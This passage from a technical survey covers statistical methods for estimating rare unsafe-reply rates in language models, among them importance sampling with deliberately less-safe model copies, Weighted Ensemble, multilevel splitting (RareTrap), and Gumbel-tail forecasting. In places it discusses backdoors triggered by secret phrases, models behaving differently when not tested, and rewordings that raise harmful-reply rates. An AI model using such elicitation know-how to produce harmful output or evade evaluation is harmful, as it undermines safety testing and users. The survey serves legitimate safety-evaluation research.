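| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
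| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many replies, even rare errors by the judge could matter. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's figure makes false alarms an unlikely explanation for the other models' results. Even if all of Olmo's flagged replies were false alarms, the judge's error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, which would account for about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on both models' refusals.

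For the proposal, Angell and colleagues use a copy of the target whose internal activity they alter as it writes, so that it refuses less often. A stronger alteration produces more harmful replies, which raises r, but it also makes the copy write less like the target, which raises D. Two other adjustments bring the proposal closer to the target. One blends the two models' probabilities for each token. The other uses the copy for only the first part of the reply and the target for the rest. In that second part, the proposal and the target give every token the same probability, so those tokens don't change the weight.

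To choose among these options, they tried many combinations on a tenth of the requests, used importance sampling to estimate how close each was to the ideal proposal, and picked the closest. They then used that combination for all requests. For each of the five models, it had the lowest error of the options they compared.

With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed well with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues estimated that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and they could estimate failure rates on the order of 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that failure rate, 95% of tests with 500 direct samples would contain no failures. The method also worked on two milder faults, sycophancy and made-up facts. On 20 leading questions for each fault, it was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was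 largest where the fault was rarest.

The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. A request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about one failure in 10,000 direct samples, and one failure is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out requests with no failures in the direct samples. It can therefore confirm little more than the order of magnitude near 1 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low for any direct test to check.

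### Rewording the request

Because each estimate took little compute, Angell and colleagues could study how much the rate depends on wording. They had another language model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each. The rewordings kept the meaning, much as different users might ask for the same thing, and used no tricks for getting around safety training. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude. The table compares the original wording of one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, with the wording that had the highest estimate.

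| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in a million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates how much a rewording typically changes the rate. The lowest estimates are also the most likely to have missed a kind of failure. But rates of 19% to 45% are easy to confirm by direct sampling. When Angell and colleagues sampled from the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies appeared sooner.

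An estimated failure rate of 1 in a million for one wording of a request is weak evidence of the risk from the request in general. A team would do better to spread its samples over several wordings than to measure one very precisely. Other rare-event methods search across prompts, and a team can also use estimates for many prompts to forecast the worst case among new ones.

### Weighted Ensemble: copying promising replies

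Importance sampling changes the model that writes the replies. Weighted Ensemble, a method from the simulation of colliding proteins, keeps the original model and changes which unfinished replies it continues. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted it to text. It starts N replies, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats these steps:

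1. Extend: the target model adds some tokens to each unfinished reply.
2. Group: the software puts replies with similar prospects of becoming unsafe into the same group.
3. Copy or drop: each group gets a share of the N places, usually an equal one. The software fills the places by drawing replies from the group at random, with probability proportional to their weights. It may draw a reply several times or not at all.
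4. Keep the total weight: the replies now in a group divide the group's old total weight equally.

When the replies are complete, the estimate is the total weight of the unsafe ones.

Suppose there are eight replies, each with a weight of 1/8. After ten tokens, seven look like refusals and one seems to be starting to comply. The software puts the two kinds in separate groups with four places each. It draws four of the refusals, giving each a weight of 7/32, and makes four copies of the other reply, each with a weight of 1/32. Half of the remaining effort then goes to a branch that would otherwise have received an eighth of it. If one of the four copies ends up unsafe and nothing else does, the estimate is 1/32. With more checkpoints, the method can divide the weight repeatedly and reach much smaller probabilities.

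The estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups. To see why, let g(x) be the probability that an unfinished reply x ends up unsafe if the target completes it, and consider the sum of w × g(x) over all the replies. At the start, nothing is written, so g is p for every reply and the sum is p. Extending a reply can raise or lower its g, but the average change is zero, because the target itself chooses the tokens. For the copying step, take a group with total weight W and m places. Each place goes to reply i with probability wᵢ/W and receives a weight of W/m, so the expected sum for the group afterward is

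m × (W/m) × Σ (wᵢ/W) g(xᵢ) = Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ)

which is what it was before. At the end, g is 1 for unsafe replies and 0 for the others, so the sum is the estimate itself, and its expected value is still p. The groups may depend on anything known so far, but not on how the replies will continue.

The grouping does affect the variance. The best groups contain replies with nearly equal g, so it hardly matters which ones the software drops. Liu and colleagues tried grouping by the judge's score of the unfinished text, but it is often hard to tell from a few words how a reply will end. Their hybrid version groups replies by the model's internal activity at first and by the score later.

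The test used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and each method was repeated 40 times. In the table, an efficiency of 2 means that direct sampling would need twice as many samples for the same variance. The efficiencies for the last two methods were calculated from the reported spread of their estimates, using the same formula.

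| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation of one estimate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 0.63 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 0.47 |

A gain of 2.16 is modest, and it comes from the best of several hybrids on this prompt (another had a gain of 1.01). The other methods in the table had higher variance than direct sampling. Variance is a harsh measure here because a few very high estimates dominate it. Direct sampling with this budget would return zero about 84% of the time, while the best hybrid returned zero about 3% of the time. The averages are too noisy to rank the methods, since the reference value is itself based on about 13 toxic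 stories in a million samples.

Liu and colleagues gave each method 1,024 samples on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories of harm, the hybrid's average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But two of the three reference rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, which are not very rare. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, the hybrid did no better than direct sampling on those two and was about five times as efficient on the third, where the rate was 0.25%. The comparison does not settle which method is better, because the developers of one method ran it and each result comes from only five repetitions.

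Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made failures more than six times as common. When they reused the old samples, the estimates from two of the hybrid versions were within about 2% of the new rate, while those from both competing methods were about 60% too low. A proposal built to produce the worst replies rarely produces the milder ones that a broader definition adds. A team that expects to revise its judge should therefore keep samples that came from the original model.

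### Other ways to reach rare replies

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* also copies and drops unfinished replies. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) brought it to language models. Rather than forming groups, the method learns a "twist function" that predicts how likely an unfinished reply is to end in the target behaviour, and it copies replies with high predictions more often. A perfect twist function would equal g and yield the ideal proposal. Learning a good one requires examples of the failure, which are scarce when the failure is rare. In one of Liu and colleagues' categories, all five attempts with this method returned zero. Four members of that team have also published an adaptive multilevel version. Multilevel methods start with an easier target, such as a mildly toxic story, and raise the threshold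 in steps.

Dorman and colleagues sample whole replies from a "tilted" distribution that favours extreme values of some score φ:

tilted probability of y ∝ exp(−λφ(y)) × P(y)

The parameter λ sets the direction and strength of the tilt. The software starts from a complete reply, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that depends on the score. After many rounds with different values of λ, a statistical procedure combines the samples and removes the effect of the tilt. In a test on a small model trained to write children's stories, the target was text that was very hard to read. With about 400 million tokens, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with the same number. The hardest texts were mostly repetition, such as a character's name that went on for dozens of syllables.

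Each reply in this procedure resembles the one before it, so the software can stay near one kind of failure for a long time. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly 100%. They conclude that those estimates are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, because a safe-or-unsafe label doesn't show whether a rewritten reply is getting closer to failure. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the method found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

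Yang and colleagues introduce iterative unalignment, which trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the software strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low. Training does not require examples of the event, only a score that guides the copy towards it. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, Yang and colleagues suggest the score could reward any attempt to delete data, since the failure requires one.

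The main tests of iterative unalignment used harmless events, such as whether a given word appears in a short text, because their true probabilities could be calculated precisely. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the tests measured how many samples were needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. In texts of 50 tokens, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and direct sampling about 92 million. Including the computing used for training, the gain was still more than 800-fold. For a more common event, with a probability of 1 in 390, iterative unalignment needed a twelfth as many samples as direct sampling but about 59 times as much computing in total. The method is thus worthwhile only for very rare events. These tests also used scores that almost define the event, and a judge's idea of a dangerous reply is harder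 to turn into such a score.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, build a tree of the most probable continuations instead of sampling at random. A judge labels the ends of the branches, and the probabilities of the harmful ones are added up. Four models gave no harmful greedy replies to 100 requests, yet the harmful share of the tree was 0.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for Mistral-7B. Because the method discards unlikely branches, the sum is a lower bound on the probability of harm within the tree's length. If the method keeps 90% of the probability at each of 20 steps, as little as 12% may remain at the end. A one-in-a-million failure would usually lie in the discarded branches.

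### What access each method needs

A company can apply any of these methods to its own model, but outside testers often see only text.

| Method | Access to the target | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Text | None |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | Text, with the option to continue an unfinished reply | A score for unfinished replies |
| Dorman and colleagues' method | Text, with the option to rewrite an ending | A score that changes gradually |
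| Tree of continuations | Token probabilities | A judge for every branch |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Usually token probabilities | Training, with examples of the failure |
| Weighted Ensemble, hybrid | Internal activity | A score for the later stages |
| Less safe copy | Weights | Examples of the behaviour |
| Iterative unalignment | Weights | Training, with a score that points towards the event |

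In this table, "weights" means the numbers that make up the model, not the weights of samples. An ordinary chat window is not enough even for the methods that need only text, because the tester must be able to stop a reply and have the model continue from that exact point. The text-only version of Weighted Ensemble also did worse than direct sampling in the story test. For an outside tester without token probabilities, direct sampling may therefore be the best choice unless the failure is very rare and the tester has a good score for it.

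### Long agent runs

These experiments used written replies rather than agents with tools, but part of the mathematics extends easily to agents. The probability of an agent run is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for the results of tool calls. If the target and the proposal work in the same environment, the environment's probabilities cancel in P(y)/Q(y), so the tester doesn't need to know how likely a web page was to return a given result. Angell and colleagues give a similar formula for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the tools.

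The main difficulty is length, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and small differences accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, a difference of about 3% per token. Over L tokens, the effective share of the samples is then roughly exp(−0.0009 × L). That is 41% for a reply of 1,000 tokens, but about 1 in 8,000 for an agent run of 10,000. Capping each ratio does not help much, as *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) points out for simulated vehicles and other systems that act in steps. Even if no ratio exceeds 1.01, the product over 10,000 tokens can reach 10⁴³.

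One remedy is to use the less safe copy only at a few important decisions, such as whether to run a destructive command, and let the target write everything else. Then only the copy's tokens affect the weight, but the tester must know in advance where the dangerous decisions occur. Another remedy is to copy some unfinished runs and drop others at regular intervals. *Foresight* (2026), a study of rare events in molecular simulations, divides long runs into blocks and resamples after each one, so that the correction factors do not build up over the whole run.

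Copying an unfinished agent run means copying its surroundings, including files, running programs and the contents of any database. This is practical in a simulated computer that software can save and restore, but impossible for a live website or a message the agent has already sent. Dorman and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it must return to the point of the cut before the agent can try a different ending.

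The weight is also harder to calculate for models that reason before they act. It depends on the probability of the whole run, including the hidden reasoning, even if the judge reads only the final answer. An outside tester cannot calculate the weight if the provider does not reveal the reasoning.

### Using the estimates in a surrogate model

At 500 samples per setting, the team's 6,000 runs would cover only 12 of its 12,000 settings, not counting any runs needed to build a proposal. The team should therefore save these methods for settings where a rare failure would matter most, and use a surrogate model to extend the results to the rest.

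A Gaussian process can use such an estimate as a noisy measurement of the log-odds. For a small rate, the noise variance is roughly the square of the relative standard error. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 with a relative standard error of 50% becomes a log-odds of −9.2 with a noise variance of 0.25. Direct sampling would need about 40,000 runs for the same precision. When every ordinary run is safe, the surrogate lacks evidence that one apparently safe setting is riskier than another, and estimates like these could provide it.

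The team can sometimes reuse the same samples for several settings. If it stores the model's scores for every possible token at each step, it can recompute P(y) for a slightly different temperature and get a second estimate without new runs. The weights become more uneven as the temperatures move apart, so this works only for nearby temperatures. The two estimates also share random errors, so the surrogate should not treat them as independent.

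A shared proposal causes a more serious version of this problem. If the less safe copy never writes the fictional stories in the earlier example, it will miss them at every setting, and every estimate will be too low. If a surrogate assumes the errors are independent, its uncertainty would shrink with each estimate added. The team can look for such errors at settings where failures are common enough to count. At a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 direct runs produce about ten failures, and the team can check whether the proposal writes the same kinds of unsafe reply in similar proportions.

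## How can rare failures be measured across many prompts?

The methods in the previous section measure one prompt at a time, but users write their own prompts. Suppose the team fixes the scaffold, tools and temperature, and wants the average unsafe rate over a population of prompts. This population, the reference distribution, might be all the prompts that a particular language model would write when asked to imitate users. If one prompt in 5,000 makes the tested model misbehave, there is an 86% chance that a random sample of 740 prompts will contain no such prompt.

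### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches such prompts in stages. Each reply gets a severity score rather than a yes or no, and the tester uses a series of rising thresholds b₁, b₂, …, bₘ, the last of which defines a failure. A reply that passes one threshold has also passed all the lower ones, so

P(severity ≥ bₘ) = P(≥ b₁) × P(≥ b₂ given ≥ b₁) × … × P(≥ bₘ given ≥ bₘ₋₁)

The equation is exact, and it replaces one tiny probability with several larger ones that are easy to measure. Au and Beck introduced the best-known version, subset simulation, to engineering in 2001. With 200 prompts per stage and levels of 10%, it works as follows:

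1. Draw 200 prompts from the reference distribution, run the model on each and rank the replies by severity.
2. Keep the top 20 prompts. The lowest severity among them becomes the next threshold.
3. Change each of the 20 prompts slightly, nine times in a row, and run the model after each change. If the new reply reaches the threshold, continue from the new prompt. If not, count the old prompt again and continue from there. This brings the sample back to 200.
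4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 20 of the 200 replies are failures, then count the failures.

Suppose the team completes three levels and finds 40 failures among the last 200 replies. The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (40/200) = 0.0002

or 1 in 5,000. The first stage took 200 runs and each later stage took 180, which makes 740. Direct sampling with 740 runs would expect 0.15 failures.

If the 200 prompts at each stage were independent, the squared relative errors of the four factors would roughly add up. They are 0.045 for each completed level and 0.02 for the last factor, so the total is 0.155 and the relative standard error is 39%. Direct sampling would need about 32,000 runs for the same precision. The true error is larger, because all the prompts in a later stage are derived from 20 earlier ones and resemble one another. Measuring a failure ten times rarer takes only one more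 level, or 180 runs, with a small loss of precision, while direct sampling would need ten times as many runs.

The changes in step 3 must not make unusual prompts more common than they should be. Let w(x) be the probability of prompt x in the reference distribution, and suppose the software proposes changing x to x′ as often as the reverse. The Metropolis rule accepts the change with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)). Moves from x to x′ then happen at a rate proportional to

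w(x) × min(1, w(x′)/w(x)) = min(w(x), w(x′))

This is the same in both directions, so the moves cancel out and the proportions stay right. If a language model writes the reference prompts, the team can avoid calculating w by cutting a prompt at a random position and having the same model write a new ending. This automatically gives each ending its proper probability.

Splitting also works when replies are random, provided the software stores each reply with its prompt and draws a fresh reply for every new prompt. The result then averages over both the prompts and the model's random token choices.

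### Why the score needs steps

For an agent that might leak passwords, the score could be 1 for searching for them, 2 for opening the password file, 3 for copying it and 4 for sending it to a stranger. Few prompts lead to a score of 4, but a slightly changed version of a prompt that got the agent to open the file is more likely to lead to a 4 than a new random prompt.

With a plain safe-or-unsafe label, all of the first 200 replies would probably score zero, leaving no basis for choosing which 20 to keep. If the software picked 20 arbitrarily and multiplied by 0.1 anyway, the estimate would fall tenfold at each stage without the prompts getting any closer to causing a failure. Partial ties are easier to handle, because if 60 of the 200 replies share the top score, the team can keep all 60 and multiply by 0.3. A judge that scores in steps of 0.25, like the one Angell and colleagues used, would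 produce many ties, because most refusals would score zero.

Eshra and colleagues, who applied subset simulation to prompts, warn that their software does not correct for ties. In one test of reply length, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, so one level made no progress. They reported no probability for that run, which took six stages and 5,500 evaluations. Multiplying by 0.1 for each of the five completed levels would have given at most 1 in 100,000. With a slightly different way of generating prompts, the same model's rate was 1 in 300.

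Splitting fails if severity jumps straight from zero to the maximum. For example, a model might behave safely unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. Its other replies would not show how close a prompt is to that phrase, so splitting would be no more likely to find it than direct sampling. It could even be less likely, because most runs would go to variants of prompts that scored high for unrelated reasons, such as when a refusal included technical detail.

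Even when the score has steps, its quality affects the precision of the estimate, as does the quality of the measure of progress in Weighted Ensemble. When Liu and colleagues tried different measures on the same event, the average estimates ranged from 5 to 13 in 100,000. The method is unbiased, so these differences come from chance.

### RareTrap: random prompts and runaway replies

Eshra and colleagues call their method RareTrap. Its main difficulty is that subset simulation was designed for continuous quantities such as wind speed, whereas text has no natural small changes. RareTrap therefore represents each prompt as a list z of 200 numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It converts the list into text using an auxiliary language model, called the prompt-generating model here. It uses only that model's embedding table, which contains one embedding for each token.

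A prompt has 40 slots. For slot ℓ, the software computes a point in the embedding space:

point for slot ℓ = μ + C^½ Q Rℓ z

Here μ is the average embedding, Rℓ is a different rotation for each slot, Q maps the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and C^½ stretches the result to match the spread of real tokens. The software draws Q and the rotations at random once, then keeps them fixed. It fills each slot with the token whose embedding is nearest to that slot's point, and sends the resulting text to the model under test. A small change in z moves all 40 points slightly, so some tokens change and others stay. The probability of z is known exactly, which makes the Metropolis rule easy to apply. The tester needs only the tested model's text output.

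The first of the two behaviours is over-generation, a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The second is degenerate repetition, a reply with a repetition score of at least 0.99. To compute the score, the software finds the fraction of a reply's two-token sequences that are distinct, does the same for three- and four-token sequences, and subtracts the product of the three fractions from 1. Reply length and the repetition score both rise in small steps, so they suit splitting well.

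Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, and two commercial models on over-generation only. The table gives over-generation rates for prompts built from the vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B. The last column shows how many failures 200 random prompts would produce on average at that rate.

| Model | Estimated rate | Runs used | Failures expected in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 200 |
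| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16% | 200 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 | 0.07 |

RareTrap first tries 200 random prompts. If at least 20 fail, a rate of 10% or more, it reports the fraction that failed and stops. This is direct sampling, with a relative standard error of about 21% at a rate of 10% and less at higher rates. RareTrap stopped at this point in 16 of the 40 tests on open models. The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" in the paper's abstract applies only to these common failures. If fewer than 20 prompts fail, RareTrap extends the first stage to 1,000 prompts and begins splitting, with 900 runs per further stage.

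Splitting helps little when the failure rate is near 1%. For GPT-5.4, 1,900 random prompts would have produced about 25 failures and a relative error of 20%, compared with 12% at best for splitting. The benefit is much clearer for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one failure.

The length scores also show that the method can still work when there is a gap in severity. For Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, the two intermediate thresholds were 637 and 1,267 tokens, and 93% of the replies in the last stage ran past 20,000. Hardly any replies ended between 1,267 and 20,000 tokens, but the prompts that produced moderately long replies still led to prompts that produced runaway replies.

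Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times in each of four configurations and compared the results with direct sampling. In every configuration, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons, because they could not check much smaller ones.

They also say the results are not deployment rates. Hardly anyone types such prompts, and the mix of prompts depends on technical choices. For Qwen3-14B, with prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, the over-generation rate was 1.0% with 20 slots, 0.39% with 40 and 0.09% with 80. With 40 slots, changing the length of z from 100 numbers to 400 raised the rate from 0.08% to 0.55%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, so the rate partly measures the filter. The rates are useful for comparing models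 on identical prompts, or one model before and after a repair.

### Learning which inputs fail

Another approach is to learn which features the failing prompts share and then sample more prompts with those features, whereas splitting makes small changes to individual prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, named after an accuracy of 99.999%, does this with mathematics problems generated from nine templates. Filling in a template's placeholders gives about 100,000 problems. The paper tests Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each final answer is a majority vote over 4 to 24 replies, and a wrong or tied vote counts as a failure.

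Errors can be extremely concentrated at a few numbers. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of GPT-OSS's failures came when the share of blue balls was 2/7. In one example, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

The researchers find such patterns with the cross-entropy method, which starts by drawing every value of each placeholder equally often. After each batch, it calculates a new probability for each value:

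new probability of a value = total weight of the failures with that value / total weight of all failures

The software weights each failure by its probability under equal draws divided by its probability under the current draws. This corrects for the current draws already producing some values more often than others. The software moves the old probabilities a tenth of the way towards the new ones and repeats the process ten times. It then mixes in 10% to 50% equal draws, so that no input becomes too rare, and estimates the overall failure rate by importance sampling.

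The saving depends mostly on how many failures fall outside the pattern. Suppose a value that comes up in 5% of problems accounts for 80% of the failures. If the tester draws it half the time, a failure with that value has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, while any other failure has a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate then needs about 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.46 times as many runs as direct sampling. Drawing the value more or less often can raise the saving to a factor of 2.5 at most, because the remaining 20% of failures become harder to find. If the value accounted for 98% of the failures, the best saving would be a factor of nearly 8.

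Voting removes occasional slips and leaves the systematic errors, which are easier to learn. The reported savings are consistent with this. The highest was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one template with 16 replies per vote. With the largest votes and 10% equal draws, the median over the 17 pairs of model and template was 4.6, and the lowest was 1.0, which is no saving. With the smallest votes, no saving in that group exceeded 5.4, and the factor of 156 fell to 1.06. This limits the method for safety testing, because a dangerous action in a single run counts even if most other runs would have been safe. The study includes no results for single replies, and its authors expect the method to work less well there.

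Precise estimates can separate models that look equally good on an ordinary test. On one template, with 16 replies per vote and a million sampled problems per model, the failure rates were 0.025% for GPT-OSS, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. Each model would average less than one error on a test of 1,000 questions. The measured rates are well above the 0.001% in the paper's title. When a model made no errors in a million problems, the researchers could conclude only that its failure rate was below about 0.0005%.

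The team could treat scaffold, tool access, temperature and parts of the prompt as placeholders and use the same method to learn which values are common among dangerous runs. But the study's version learns only from failures, and at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the team's 6,000 runs would probably include none. The method also adjusts each placeholder separately, so if a scaffold is dangerous only with full tool access, the method will choose both more often but waste runs on combinations that include only one of them.

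### Searching for inputs or extrapolating from activations

Research on this problem for language models began with Wu and Hilton's 2024 paper on low-probability estimation, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, contrasts searching for inputs that cause the failure with extrapolating from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs.

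The researchers estimated how often a model, given a random input, picks a particular target token as its top-scoring next token. They chose this event because it is simple enough to check. Every token in the input is drawn independently, which gives, for example, random hexadecimal digits or a string of unconnected English words. The researchers used eight such distributions and three small models with one, two and four layers. The target tokens had true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, known from about four billion direct samples. Each estimation method could use only as much computing as about 65,000 runs of the model.

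Both search methods use importance sampling. They use gradients, which show how the target's score would change if a given input token changed. The simpler method makes helpful tokens more likely at each position, independently of the other positions. The second one wanders through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and visits each input with probability proportional to

w(x) × exp(score of the target on x / T)

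where T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together, and it did better on the larger models. The simpler method did better on the smaller ones.

Extrapolation can estimate a failure rate without finding a single failing input. The main version records the model's final activations, the numbers from which it computes its token scores, on ordinary inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target output and one containing everything else, then combines every first part with every second part. With 60,000 inputs, this gives 3.6 billion artificial examples, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

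In ARC's comparison, both search methods beat extrapolation. The researchers still consider extrapolation more promising, because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger could pose the same problem. They note that multilevel splitting would not solve this problem, because it also has to find failing examples.

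The ranking depends on how the researchers scored the methods. An estimate of zero would have received an infinitely bad score, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities, which someone testing a real model wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scores the unadjusted estimates on the same eight distributions. The search methods often found no failing input for the rarest targets and returned zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets.

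The same paper introduces a version of splitting that works on activations instead of text. It fits a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and moves through it in stages. The severity score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it rises smoothly and reaches zero when the target becomes the top-scoring token. The estimates were less biased than those from extrapolation but more scattered. Splitting did better or about equally well when overestimates and underestimates carried similar penalties, and extrapolation did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A safety team will often prefer to penalize underestimates more, but that scoring rule partly rewards a method for its tendency to overestimate.

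Both activation methods can also count activations that no real text would produce. The reference values are uncertain too. At a probability of 1 in a billion, four billion samples contain about four hits, so the relative standard error is 48%.

*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to search through whole inputs. Each proposed change normally requires a full evaluation of the model and its gradients, so Cao and colleagues added a quick gradient-based test that discards poor proposals first. On the one-layer model this cut the running time by 16.4% with similar accuracy, and the two- and four-layer models also ran faster. On GPT-2, a 2019 model that is larger than these but tiny by current standards, both the original and the faster method gave estimates far from the true values. Cao and colleagues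 suspect that the search hardly ever reached the failing inputs when the probability was near 1 in a billion, and the speedup does not solve that problem.

### From single tokens to dangerous acts

ARC points out that a single token is rarely dangerous, and that a simple filter could block one that was. It says the behaviours worth worrying about probably involve long texts or many actions. The formal definition can still cover these behaviours if the single token comes from a judge instead of the model being tested. The tester lets the model write a full reply, asks the judge a question about it, such as whether the code contains a bug, and defines the failure as the judge ending its answer with "YES".

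This makes the event easy to define but hard to estimate. The gradient methods work because a small change in the input changes the target's score smoothly. If the model first writes a thousand tokens, the same change may leave the reply unchanged or make it very different, so the gradient no longer shows which way to move. A search for high judge scores will also find harmless replies that the judge scores highly by mistake. If true failures occur once in a billion replies and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless reply in 10,000, it produces 100,000 false alarms for every true failure.

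*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* studies whole replies. It starts with harmful requests that the small model Qwen 3 4B refused 100 times in a row, and the task is to predict which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. Its method, Logit Path Extrapolation, uses the path between the original model and a second one. The method separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. A whole reply is much closer to a dangerous act than a single token is, but separating risky prompts from safe ones is easier than estimating the average failure rate over a population of prompts.

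RareTrap can already handle complete replies from commercial models. To measure dangerous behaviour, it mainly needs a severity score that varies as smoothly as reply length. A tester with access to token probabilities could use the log-odds that the model takes the harmful option at a decisive point, such as when it chooses whether to issue a forbidden tool call. Prompts with log-odds of −12, −8 and −4 would almost always look equally safe in a single run, although their unsafe rates are about 1 in 160,000, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 55. Splitting could use those differences to move towards more dangerous prompts. An outside tester who sees only text would have to define the intermediate steps using visible signs, such as how far an agent got before it stopped.

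## Do estimates made before release match what happens in use?

To forecast a model's behavior in use, a team must extrapolate from a few hundred or thousand test queries to the millions of similar queries that users will send. It must also extrapolate from test conditions to real ones, where people write different queries, tools return live results and there are fewer signs that the model is being tested. Researchers have mostly studied these two problems separately, and a method can handle one well without addressing the other.

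### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries produces dangerous behaviour in 1% of runs. Among 100,000 queries from the same source, there will probably be worse ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how much worse with what they call the Gumbel-tail method:

1. Draw m queries at random and measure the unsafe rate p of each.
2. Convert each rate to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
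3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of the m queries that score at least as high, which is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points: log(share) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the highest rate among n queries, set the share to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries adds the same amount to ψ. That is the same as multiplying −log p by a fixed factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach a rate of 0.001 and the top 0.1% reach 0.01. With logarithms to base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so the factor is 2/3, and the line continues like this:

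| Queries | −log₁₀ p | Unsafe rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 3 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.1% | 2 | 0.01 |
| Top 0.01% | 1.33 | 0.05 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.89 | 0.13 |

The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour in about 13% of runs. This forecast is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the rate for the top 0.1% were 0.005 instead of 0.01, the forecast would drop to 4%, and at 0.02 it would rise to 29%.

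The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the share of draws above a high value x shrinks like exp(−(x − μ)/β), where μ and β are constants. The logarithm of that share, plotted against x, is therefore a straight line with slope −1/β.

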